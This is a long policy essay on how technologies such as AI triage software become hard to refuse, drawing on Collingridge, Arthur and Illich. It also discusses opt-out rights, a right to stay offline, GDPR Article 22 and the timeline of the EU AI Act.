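The system that ranks emergency patients could become necessary in all these ways. Nurses who can triage without it might leave, insurers might send their patients to hospitals that use it, and courts might start to treat unaided triage as careless. These changes can also cause one another. Once most hospitals use such systems, for instance, judges may consider them normal practice and nursing schools may stop teaching triage without them. Even if a government then removed the legal expectation, few nurses would be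 able to work without the software.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often miss their chance to make choices about a technology. At first, they can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

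*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are plain, but change is hard because of entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes difficult to remove as skills, routines and other systems come to depend on it. Hughes's idea of technological momentum describes much the same resistance to change.

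Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, because he thought people deciding about a new technology don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone the odds of each. He therefore concentrated on making it easy to change course. He recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. He also favoured systems that still work tolerably well when somebody has made a mistake, and options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they abandon them. And he wanted societies to keep several technologies available so that they did not depend on any one.

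For the hospital, this advice might mean a one-year contract, a trial in one part of the department, records in a format that other software can read, and regular shifts in which nurses triage without the system. All of these take money or effort. Genus and Stirling describe a trade-off between flexibility and economies of scale, since a system of many small units leaves more options open than a system of a few very large ones but gives up the savings of size.

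Planners can also help create the need they are planning for, in what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear shortages make generous forecasts of demand and build power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecasts appear to have been right. Similarly, a hospital that expects to have triage software could train fewer triage nurses, and the resulting shortage would seem to prove that it needed the software.

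Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth having. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes that flexibility would help correct might also turn out to be rare or trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as the search for an AIDS treatment was, it may be reasonable to accept less flexibility in order to move faster.

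A hospital can often decide whether to have staff work some shifts without its AI system, even without an exact forecast of the chance that it will have to withdraw the system suddenly. Suppose these shifts cost £40,000 a year and would save £800,000 in harm and disruption if that happened. They are worth paying for if the chance of a sudden withdrawal in any year is more than 40,000 ÷ 800,000, or 5%. The managers may not know whether the chance is 8% or 20% but still be confident that it is above 5%. They would also be guessing at the £800,000, though, and with a wholly new kind of technology they might not be able to guess at all.

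Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He proposes that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct, which is a more modest rule than Collingridge's. A health service could follow it by keeping nurse-led triage in some hospitals while others try the software. This would also let it compare the two.

### How a staffed counter can lose

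A service that people provide in person can disappear even though many users prefer it and nobody set out to abolish it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modeled how this can happen with technologies that have increasing returns, meaning they become more worth using as more people use them. His simplest illustration is an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to drive on. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone has a reason to use it.

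Suppose people sign up for a benefits service one at a time, and each chooses between an app (A) and a counter with staff (B). So far, n_A people have chosen the app and n_B the counter. As more people use them, the app gets more money for improvements, and the counter gets more branches and longer hours. Half of the users like apps (Arthur would call them R-agents), and the other half would rather talk to a person (S-agents). The table gives Arthur's formula, with invented numbers, for what each type of user gets from each option.

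| | App (A) | Counter (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **R: prefers the app** | a_R + r·n_A = 8 + 2n_A | b_R + r·n_B = 5 + 2n_B |
| **S: prefers the counter** | a_S + s·n_A = 5 + 2n_A | b_S + s·n_B = 10 + 2n_B |

The terms a and b measure how much each kind of user initially likes the app and the counter, while r and s measure how much each kind gains from every earlier user of the same option. An S-agent who is the first person to use a new service gets 10 from the counter and 5 from the app, and so chooses the counter. But if the first three people all happen to be R-agents, they choose the app, and the next S-agent gets 5 + 6 = 11 from the app and only 10 from the counter. That S-agent therefore chooses the app, as does everyone afterward, and the app's lead keeps growing.

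S-agents switch to the app once n_A − n_B is greater than (b_S − a_S)/s, which here is 2.5, so the app needs a lead of three. R-agents switch to the counter once n_B − n_A is greater than (a_R − b_R)/r, which here is 1.5, so the counter needs a lead of two. Until one of these leads is reached, each new arrival is equally likely to move the lead one step either way. The chance that the app gets three ahead before the counter gets two ahead is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

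Everyone can therefore end up using the app even though the people who prefer the counter have the stronger preference. If everyone used the counter instead, each S-agent would be 5 better off and each R-agent only 3 worse off. Assuming we can add up different people's gains and losses, users are worse off overall with the app. Each user chose sensibly, and the outcome depended on who happened to sign up first.

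It also becomes harder to reverse. When the app is three ahead, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next S-agent to use the counter. After another twenty people have chosen the app, the payment would have to exceed 41. Arthur concludes that small subsidies won't revive an option that has lost, while large ones may drive out the winner instead. This is Collingridge's problem again, because a small payment is enough only while hardly anyone can see a need for it.

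In his model, Arthur assumes that people keep whatever they chose, so the early counter users still have their counter. In practice, a manager who saw that no new users were coming would probably close it, and the people who had chosen it would lose it too.

But a counter doesn't necessarily have increasing returns. If the number of clerks stays the same, each person who moves to the app shortens the queue for everyone still in it. The counter then has what Arthur calls diminishing returns, because it becomes less worth using as more people use it. He shows that two options with diminishing returns will share the users, since people turn to whichever has fallen behind. A manager who dismisses clerks as fast as customers leave prevents this, because the queue never gets shorter. So the counter's decline may look like the customers' choice when it partly results from a staffing decision.

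### Whether anyone could have chosen better

Real technologies have benefited from early leads. *Nuclear Power Reactors*, a 1990 study of lock-in, reports that light-water reactors had a large head start when a market for civilian nuclear power emerged and were entrenched by the time other designs were ready. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think economists are too quick to treat such histories as mistakes. An early choice may have lasting effects without doing harm, and people may come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In their view, the market has failed only if people could have known about a better option and had a workable way to get it. They argue that such cases are very hard to establish, and call the most famous one, the QWERTY keyboard, "highly problematic".

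They also point out that people who lose out have a reason to look for a better arrangement. In the benefits example, each S-agent could pay an R-agent 4 to use the counter, and both would be 1 better off than if everyone used the app. But thousands of strangers are unlikely to organise this. Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that if organising it costs more than people would gain, it isn't an improvement.

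That seems a fair argument about waste, though a benefits agency could keep the counter open without its users having to organise anything. It is less relevant to control, because even if closing the counter is efficient and everyone involved was well informed, people who need the service afterwards can only use the app.

### Radical monopoly

In Arthur's model, the counter loses because the app gains more users. A tool can also change its surroundings so much that people can no longer meet a need in the old way. Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society, called this a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). An ordinary monopoly limits the choice of brand. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. A monopoly is radical when one type of product becomes the only way to meet a pressing need and rules out what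 people could do for themselves.

Cars were Illich's main example. He argued that they had practically ruled out walking and cycling in Los Angeles, and would have done so whichever company made them. Highways built for cars cut through neighbourhoods and put the places people need to reach further apart, which adds to the need for cars. People who never buy a car still have to live in a city built for cars.

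Illich also described how undertakers took over funerals in Mexico. A generation earlier, families had done everything except dig the grave and bless the body. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they had trouble finding customers because people still knew how to bury their dead. The funeral homes then gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the church service and embalming. Legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory by the time Illich was writing, but only after the funeral homes had gained control of the cemeteries.

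He also noticed that "many more people are against cars than are against driving them". Each driver thinks the pollution from one car is insignificant and feels no less free while driving. The students who used TikTok and wished it would disappear were in a similar position, although they could have simply deleted the app, while a driver might have to move house to give up a car.

Illich probably overrated what people can do unaided. He wrote that they have a native capacity for healing, but families could never take out an appendix at home. A tool that does something nobody could do before hasn't deprived anyone of an ability. His idea fits the ranking system better, because nurses already knew how to decide who should be seen first. If the hospital then rebuilt its emergency department with one triage desk instead of four, and redesigned its forms for the software, it would need the system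 even if the nurses' judgment was just as good.

### The internet, from option to obligation

The internet went from an option to a practical obligation within about a generation. At first, lawyers were more concerned that people might be denied access. In 2009 the French Constitutional Council struck down a law that would have let the authorities cut off a person's internet access without a judge's oversight (Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk, *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, 2025). It reasoned that people needed the internet to communicate freely. In 2012 the legal scholars Paul De Hert and Dariusz Kloza saw more benefits than disadvantages in giving internet access the highest legal protection.

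Nine years later, in Völkerrechtsblog's *It's All About Choice* (2021), Kloza raised the opposite worry, that using the internet had become a de facto obligation for people exercising their rights or carrying out their duties. He wrote that some services were available mainly or only online, and his examples were banking, applications for social assistance and the forms on which travellers gave their whereabouts. These examples don't establish how quickly each service changed or how many people it shut out.

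The examples also differ in why people need the internet. A bank's customer may still have a branch, but it may be far away and have short opening hours. Someone applying for benefits may have no other way to apply. The traveller is legally required to complete a form and can only do so online. These problems need different remedies, such as reopening branches for the bank's customer or dropping the form for the traveller.

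A technology can become necessary without any single decision to make it so. Suppose a benefits office offers its form online as a convenience. Applicants who like computers use it, and the office improves it for them. The queue at the desk shrinks, and the office saves money by opening the desk only two mornings a week. More people then apply online because the desk is usually closed. Finally, a manager points out that the desk costs a lot per application, and closes it. Each step is sensible given the one before, and no one has to ask whether claimants should need the internet.

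Other institutions adjust, as cities adjusted to the car. Once most people are online, an office may see no reason to print its notices, and someone without a connection has to go online even to find out where to complain. Kużelewska and colleagues add that such a person may find it harder to keep up relationships when everyone else communicates digitally.

Governments are still moving public services online. The European Union aims to have all of its public services online by 2030, according to Kużelewska and colleagues, although a Council of Europe assembly reported in 2023 that more than 40% of Europe's population lacked basic digital skills. For these people, the problem is ability as well as choice, because a connection, equipment and training take money or time.

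A service can sometimes regain an alternative that it has lost. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled on the interior ministry's decision to accept certain immigration applications only online. The court found no general constitutional right to paper procedures, but it held that the state had to ensure normal access to public services. That meant supporting people who lacked digital tools or skills, and providing another route for those who still couldn't use the system. The ministry had done neither, so its online-only requirement was unlawful. The ruling does more for people who can't use the internet than for people who would rather not. The idea that people who would rather not use it should also have a right to stay offline is newer. Kużelewska and Kloza's *Series editors' preface* (2025) says that when one of them proposed it in 2021, it probably seemed "a bit mischievous".

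### Whether necessity ends control

People can't do without electricity, but they still have some control over it. Governments set safety standards for wiring, regulators limit prices, and households in many countries can change supplier. Societies also decide how to generate electricity. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and met its demand from other sources.

A modern country could hardly give up vaccination without bringing back diseases that kill children, yet it can still reject a particular vaccine. In 1999 American health authorities stopped recommending the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, after they linked the vaccine to a rare bowel obstruction in infants. The manufacturer withdrew it. The rest of the vaccination programme continued, and safer rotavirus vaccines arrived some years later.

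A society can depend on a kind of technology and still choose among its particular forms. A hospital is unlikely to give up electricity, but it would replace dangerous wiring, and a country can close a dangerous power station. A hospital that could no longer manage without some ranking system might still be able to replace a bad one. It would need a rival product, records that the new product could read, and enough information to tell that the old one was bad. Having five suppliers to choose from would help little if the fault lay in an AI model that all five products were built on.

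When a technology becomes necessary, people lose some of their bargaining power because they can no longer choose to do without it. A customer can refuse to pay a high price for a product they can live without, but a town can't credibly threaten to switch off its electricity. People therefore need rules on price and quality more than they did when they could still refuse the technology.

Some of those rules also become harder to enforce. American authorities could stop using the rotavirus vaccine at once partly because doctors could still protect children by treating the dehydration that makes the illness dangerous. But if a regulator found a serious fault in a hospital's ranking system and no nurse there could triage unaided, switching it off might cause more harm than leaving it on. A hospital that wants to be able to switch off a system in an emergency has to keep some way of working without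 it, even if it never expects to go back to working that way.

Illich thought that rules and standards could make matters worse. He argued that when consumers organise to get safer cars and wider roads, they trust cars more, society comes to depend on cars more heavily, and people who would rather walk are worse off. He was right that improving a technology can entrench it. Safe wiring also makes people more dependent on electricity, but that is no reason to tolerate house fires. His warning matters more where people still have an alternative worth keeping. For example, any money and staff time a hospital spends on improving the ranking system is not available for training nurses to work without it.

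## The right to refuse and what refusing costs

While an alternative to a technology still exists, the law can give people a right to use that alternative, usually through an opt-out. An opt-out lets a person decline the technology and still receive the service, though some opt-outs are useless in practice.

### What an opt-out needs

Refusal is well established in medical research. Researchers tell people a study's purpose, procedures and risks, and participants in nearly all studies can withdraw at any time. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, draws on this model to consider what meaningful consent to AI would involve. Patients who decline to join a trial should still get ordinary treatment, and their doctors should not hold the refusal against them. A person who wants to refuse AI similarly needs notice that the system is there, a real alternative,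 no penalty for choosing it, and the chance to change their mind.

Suppose a council uses AI to score social housing applications but lets applicants ask for a human assessor instead. The table shows what can happen to an applicant if the council gets only one of these things wrong.

| What is missing | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Notice | The offer of an assessor is on page nine of the terms, and she never learns that software scored her |
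| A real alternative | The assessor types her answers into the same software and reads out the score |
| Freedom from penalty | The assessor takes fourteen weeks, and other people get the vacant flats in the meantime |
| A chance to change her mind | She accepts the software, gets a score she can't understand, and finds it is too late to ask for an assessor |

In every row, the council could truthfully say that it offers an opt-out.

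Some alternatives still depend on the technology they are supposed to replace. Dao (2026) reports in *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era* that since July 2025, Vietnamese officials have had to check a citizen's digital identity account even when the citizen hands in paper forms in person. Dao also reports that Germany's national railway requires a mobile number or email address from people who buy certain discount tickets in person.

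A penalty for refusing is harder to define. Suppose the council's assessors used to take four weeks and the software takes two days. An applicant who chooses an assessor and waits four weeks is worse off than applicants assessed by the software, but no worse off than before the software was introduced. If the council has since dismissed most of its assessors and she waits fourteen weeks, she is worse off by either comparison. The constitution of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein guarantees access to government services in person, in writing and electronically, and adds that "no one may be disadvantaged as a result of the method of access". Read strictly, this would require an assessor to be as fast as the software, which is hardly possible. A more practical rule would require the council to hold her place in the queue, so that she does not lose a flat by choosing the slower method.

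A fee can also penalize people for refusing. Belgian consumers are entitled to a basic package of non-digital banking services until 2031, but banks may charge up to €62.50 a year for it, according to Febelfin's *Universal banking service extended for 5 years* (2026). A pensioner on a small income might give up and try to use the app to avoid a charge that a wealthy customer would barely notice.

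Some choices are also hard to undo. The council can reassess an application, but it may not be able to retrieve personal data that its supplier has already used to train another model. Applicants need to know this before they agree to the software.

### The right not to use the internet

Lawyers have mostly discussed refusal in relation to the internet, which had already gone from optional to obligatory. *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kloza, Kużelewska et al., 2025) collects work on a possible human right to do without it. Dao's "right to remain offline" is nearly the same idea, that nobody should have to go online to exercise their rights or meet everyday obligations. Dao sees it as both a freedom in itself and a way to protect other rights, such as access to the courts.

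Supporters disagree about whether protecting refusal requires a new right. Dao derives such a right from autonomy, equality, privacy and access to public services, but wants legislators to write it into law. Kużelewska and colleagues argue that existing European human rights law is strong enough to protect people who stay offline, and that a separate right would face significant challenges in highly digital societies.

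The existing grounds protect some people better than others. Kloza distinguishes people who do not want to use the internet from those who cannot afford it and those who are unable to use it. Equality law can help the last two groups, because an online-only service puts poor, old and disabled people at a particular disadvantage. Someone who could easily go online but prefers paper has to rely on autonomy or privacy. In Völkerrechtsblog, Kloza pointed to a 1985 case in which the European Commission of Human Rights found that a school could require a uniform without violating the right to education, even if a pupil who refused could not attend. A school might argue that it can require pupils to use the internet in the same way.

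Belgian courts have dealt with this problem for over twenty years. At the end of 2002, the legislature replaced the printed official journal, which publishes new laws, with a website and kept only three paper copies. The Constitutional Court struck down the change in 2004 because it deprived many people of effective access to official texts. A new act added a free telephone helpdesk, and the court upheld the act in 2007. The court therefore required help for people without the internet, but didn't require a printed journal for people who preferred one.

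Lagasse and Van Drooghenbroeck, in *Human rights and digital divide*, describe how Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, has since applied the same reasoning to school records, court hearings by video and a compulsory online register of cats. Both work for the section that writes this advice. In their view, Belgian law already partly protects a right not to use the internet, at least for people who struggle with digital tools, but it requires only "reasonable and proportionate" measures. Private companies also have weaker duties than public bodies, unless they provide something essential, such as banking.

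In *Digitalisation of public services in Belgium*, Degrave (2025) wants the constitution to guarantee everyone the choice of exercising their rights online or offline. In May 2024 Belgium opened Article 23 of its constitution, which covers economic, social and cultural rights, to an amendment that could include this guarantee. A later parliament still had to agree on the amendment.

Brussels has gone some way towards the same goal through ordinary legislation. A 2024 law lets its public bodies move their services online but requires them to keep a counter, a telephone service and contact by post. Several associations and two trade unions challenged the law's exceptions, including one that excused public bodies from measures that would be a disproportionate burden. The Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt 126/2025* (2025) rejected the challenge but interpreted the exceptions narrowly. A public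 body may replace one of the three channels only with a non-digital alternative that is at least as good, such as travelling visits, and may not drop the guarantee because of the burden.

The Brussels governments told the court that before this law, fundamental rights alone could not have stopped an authority from closing a counter (Cour constitutionnelle, 2025). Three weeks after the ruling, Belgium's federal government approved a draft law requiring every federal service to keep at least one non-digital channel at no extra cost. The government said the draft wrote an existing obligation into law (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, *Obligation de mise à disposition d’un moyen de communication non numérique*, 2025). If the Brussels governments were right, a later parliament could remove the protection by repealing an ordinary law, which is a good reason to put the protection in the constitution.

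Most Europeans have less protection than this. Dao finds no enforceable right to offline services in EU law. The European Commission has promised that public services will always be accessible in person, but nobody can enforce that promise in court.

Even a perfect right to stay offline would not let people refuse AI. An office can scan a paper form sent by post and have software assess it. An emergency department can use software to set a patient's place in the queue, even if the patient has never owned a phone.

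### Decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to a right to refuse AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic loan refusal would usually qualify, but a film recommendation would not.

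An organisation may use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

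The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 fairly broadly. In December 2023 it ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

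These rulings make it harder for a company to hide an automated decision behind a person who only passes it on. They could also prevent a deployment if an organisation wanted a fully automated system and no exception applied. But an organisation can usually avoid the prohibition by having a person make the decision with the software's help. The hospital's ranking system would probably fall outside Article 22 because a nurse can move patients up or down, though a court might disagree if nurses accepted almost every ranking.

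Human intervention can still involve AI. A bank employee who reconsiders a loan may look at the same score again. Many uses of AI, such as drafting letters or tutoring, don't involve a decision about anyone in this sense. Dao notes that no article of the GDPR gives people a right to receive a service in person or on paper. The regulation mostly strengthens control in operation, and people can seldom use it to keep AI out of their own cases.

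### Analog privilege

Some people can avoid automated treatment without any legal right to do so. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title term as the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from humans instead. She cites a parent's account of American child welfare software that could flag poor families for possible child mistreatment when they sought publicly funded mental health care, but did not detect families who paid private therapists for the same conditions.

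Lévesque separates AI systems that benefit the people they are used on from systems that harm them, and she does not claim that avoiding AI is always better. The powerless are those who cannot get access to a beneficial system or get out of a harmful one, while powerful people can choose in both cases. Frequent travellers, for example, pay for facial recognition that gets them through border checks faster.

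Lévesque (2024), in *The Future is Analog (If You Can Afford It)*, also describes how Meta moderated posts on its social networks. Algorithms judged what most users posted and could take it down at once. A small group of prominent users got up to four layers of human review, and their posts stayed up in the meantime. These users did not buy this treatment directly, and Meta did not tell them they had it.

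One objection is that AI gives poorer people services they never had. A tenant facing eviction who uses legal software may be worse off than a landlord with a lawyer but better off than a tenant with no help. Lévesque accepts that some AI may reduce social divides, but we can't tell from her examples how often it does. Her description of AI output as crude guesses is also dated. If legal software came to give better advice than an average lawyer, a tenant who paid to avoid it would be wasting money.

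Whether poorer people gain depends partly on what happens to the services they already had. Suppose a legal aid office has enough lawyers to help 200 of the 1,000 tenants who need it each year, and it buys software that can give the other 800 some useful advice. If the office keeps its lawyers, those 800 gain and nobody loses. If it replaces the lawyers with the software, the 800 still gain, but the other 200 may lose a lawyer they would have had. In either case, the office could report that it had extended legal help to everyone.

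In the second office, only tenants with savings could still hire a lawyer privately. Lévesque describes this inequality, which would exist even if the software had helped most tenants. A right to refuse would reduce it only if the office kept some lawyers for people who opted out. Lévesque proposes a "right to be an exception", which would let people bypass an automated system based on the merits of their case instead of their wealth or status. Someone would have to judge those merits, though, and well-educated applicants would probably argue their cases better.

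### What refusal costs other people

Keeping a second way of providing a service costs money, and the cost per person rises as fewer people use it. A staffed desk that costs £200,000 a year costs £10 a visit if 20,000 people come and £400 a visit if only 500 do. At some point the agency could help more people by spending the money on something else.

The groups that challenged the Brussels law asked why an authority facing a heavy burden should give up the offline alternative rather than the digital system. That is a fair question before the authority builds the digital system, but less so once most people prefer using it. Dao adds that an offline channel is a useful backup when a computer system crashes or is attacked. That is true up to a point, but a desk staffed for 500 visitors could not suddenly serve 20,000.

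The savings from closing the desk can also be misleading, because some of the money a government saves by going online may be owed to people who have stopped asking for it. In a French survey that Dao cites, 23% of respondents had given up on a public service or benefit they were entitled to because the online procedure was too complicated.

Refusal can also burden particular people, as when a patient who declines a machine ranking still needs a place in the queue. Sometimes people can't opt out individually. Suppose seven of the eight people in a meeting want an AI program to record and summarise it. If the eighth objects, either the others go without a summary or the program records someone who refused. Agreeing on a rule before the meeting would at least give everyone a say.

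Another objection is that refusing alone does almost nothing to stop a technology from becoming standard. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, one more customer choosing the counter over the app hardly affects the app's lead. Kane observes that people who give up smartphones to protect their data also lose a way of staying connected to their community, while the companies carry on much as before. An opt-out may even help a technology spread, because the people who object most strongly can leave instead of campaigning against it. Meta's prominent users, for instance, had little reason to complain about automated moderation that seldom affected them.

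### When many people refuse

If enough people refuse, they can change what an institution finds worthwhile. Bender and Muldowney (2026) argue in *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you* that if most patients refuse AI scribes, institutions will find it harder to claim efficiency gains and to give each clinician more patients.

The same reasoning applies to any office that buys AI to save money. Suppose it handles N cases a year, pays F for the software, and saves s on each case the software handles. Each refusal costs an extra c, because staff have to run a separate process. If a share q of people refuse, the office's yearly gain is

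(1 − q)·N·s − F − q·N·c

If the office handles 10,000 cases, pays £30,000 for the licence, saves £6 a case and spends an extra £4 on each refusal, it gains £30,000 when nobody refuses. Each refusal reduces the gain by £10, which nobody would notice, but the gain disappears if 30% of people refuse. If the software saved £20 a case, about 71% would have to refuse to eliminate the gain, so this kind of pressure weakens as AI gets better or cheaper.

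People who would like the system removed may still not refuse it, because each would bear the full inconvenience of refusing and have almost no effect on whether the system stays. Similarly, one parent cannot end a rat race by keeping their own child away from AI. If refusals rise, the office could also make the alternative slower or harder to find. A rule against penalties therefore protects more than the individual who refuses, because without one an institution can discourage refusals before there are enough to affect the outcome.

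Campaigning can achieve more than separate refusals. In Lire et Écrire's *Bruxelles numérique* (2024), a member of the Brussels parliament says the first version of the Brussels law offered no alternative to digital services, and credits hundreds of associations with getting one added. The federal draft law at first required only one non-digital channel. In January 2026, 429 organisations signed an open letter demanding a counter, a telephone service and post. Lire et Écrire's *PV Atelier Loi Matz*, the minutes of a campaign meeting, records that the minister's office had agreed by March to defend all three, although the other governing parties had yet to accept the change. The campaigners took this as proof that their pressure worked. They had asked the government to make one rule for everybody rather than organising a mass refusal of online forms, which many of the people they spoke for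 could not have filled in anyway.

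## Collective decisions about where AI may be used

Individual refusals and promises to hold back can't end a rat race, because each person still does better by adopting the technology, as in the two-parent game. As long as that is true, only a rule that binds everyone in the race can end it.

A race to adopt AI usually involves far fewer people than everyone in the world. Suppose ten hospitals compete in one region, and each hospital without ranking software loses 1% of its patients to each rival that has it. If a rule bars nine of them from using the software, each of the nine loses 1% of its patients to the tenth, which it can probably tolerate. If the tenth could expand and take 30% from each, the nine would soon ask for the rule to be repealed.

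The rule also has to make cheating unprofitable. A hospital would lose by cheating, on average, when *d* × *p* is greater than *a*, where *a* is what it would gain, *d* is the probability that inspectors would notice, and *p* is the fine. Hundreds of people see ranking software at work, so inspectors might notice it four times out of five. Any fine above £250,000 would then deter a hospital that stood to gain £200,000. A chatbot at home is much easier to hide. If the advantage were worth £500 to a family and schools caught one family in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed £50,000, which no legislature would pass. For homework, basing grades on supervised examinations would work better, because that removes the advantage.

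Somebody also has to be able to make the rule. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when a group's members cannot "come together" to choose goals. The parents in a country are in roughly this position, because they have no meeting where they could decide what homework should involve.

### The instruments

| Instrument | Who holds the power | When they can use it | How they can reverse it |
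|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | A legislature, or a regulator it has authorised | At any time, though most cheaply before the use spreads | By repealing or amending the law |
| Moratorium | A legislature, or a body such as a hospital board | Usually before adoption | It lapses on its end date unless they renew it |
| Purchasing rule | Whoever pays, such as a health ministry or a group of hospitals | Before a contract, and at renewal | By changing the rule, though signed contracts usually run on |
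| Trial with an end date | The deployer, or a regulator that permits the trial | Before full adoption | The system goes unless someone decides to keep it |
| Assessment before use | The deployer, sometimes with a regulator checking | Before the system's first use | By reassessing, although the system is then already running |
| Bargaining with staff | A union and an employer | When an agreement is due for renewal, or the employer needs consent | By renegotiating |

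Unlike a ban, which stays in force until its opponents win a vote to end it, a moratorium on an AI system expires unless its supporters win a vote to extend it. Italy suspended most use of facial-recognition cameras in public places in 2021, with an exception for fighting crime. The suspension was due to end after two years, and parliament had to vote again to extend it.

In a trial, the people who want the system have to make the case for keeping it. This helps only if the hospital can still work without the system when the trial ends, so the trial needs the kind of preparation for withdrawal that Collingridge recommended.

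Purchasing rules apply only to institutions whose spending the buyer controls, but a large buyer can use them to secure terms that no single hospital could. A supplier can afford to lose one hospital that insists on the right to end its contract early, but perhaps not a health service that buys for two hundred. Officials can often change these rules without a vote in parliament, so the rules are quick to adopt but also easy to drop unnoticed.

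Staff can bargain over deployment even where the law gives them no say. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, Hollywood's studios agreed not to require screenwriters to use AI, though a writer could choose to use it with the company's consent. Because the agreement covered all the major studios, none could gain an advantage over the others by imposing AI on its writers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts this kind of bargaining among the early forms of resistance to AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. But a union represents its members, so nurses might accept the ranking system in return for a promise of no redundancies without patients having any part in the deal.

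### What the EU's AI Act decides

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans some outright, allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses on conditions, and leaves most others unregulated or requires only transparency.

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are decisions about where AI may be used. Among other things, they cover certain kinds of social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The clearest example is the ban on using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may be able to use such software on its customers, but a school must not use it on its pupils, even if the software is accurate, a teacher checks every result and the head wants it.

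In 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two bans, on AI that produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Companies may still develop the underlying technical ability, but they may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to produce such material.

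The human oversight duties apply to systems that the Act permits. Its list of high-risk uses includes marking students' work, screening job applicants and ranking emergency patients, so the hospital's ranking system is lawful if it meets the conditions. The supplier must design the system so that the person supervising it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The hospital must assign a supervisor with the necessary training and authority, and must suspend use if it has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk.

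These duties strengthen the nurse's control while the system is in operation. She must be able to set aside a ranking "in any particular situation", but that doesn't give her a say in whether the department uses the system. The Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but does not itself require their agreement. Patients get less than workers do. Van Kolfschooten (2024) observes in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* that the Act mainly sets rules for developers rather than giving rights to individuals.

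The fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27, comes closer to the decision to deploy. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must complete one before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. So must companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will supervise the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

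The hospital would therefore have to write down, before it ranks any patients, what happens to someone the software places too low. That is useful, but Article 27 does not require the public approval that Green also wanted, or specify how bad the findings must be before a hospital has to give up its plan. The 2026 regulation makes the assessment easier to complete. Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, possibly through an automated tool. This will save small organisations some work, but a hospital that has already chosen its supplier could complete the questionnaire without reconsidering that choice.

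The Act also requires every member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox" running by 2 August 2027, in which a supplier can test a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. One aim is to speed up access to the market. Testing in a sandbox can reveal that a system is unsafe, but it is meant to establish how to bring the system into use, so a hospital's staff and patients would need another opportunity to argue that they don't want it.

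### What is in force

By early December 2026, the bans applied, but the oversight duties and the fundamental rights assessment did not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 regulation postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, including those in education and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Provision | What it governs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
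| The eight original bans | Whether anyone may use AI for certain purposes or in certain places | Since 2 February 2025 |
| The two bans on sexual images | Whether anyone may sell or use AI to make them | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight duties | How people supervise high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Fundamental rights assessment | What some deployers must consider before first use | From 2 December 2027 |

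Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

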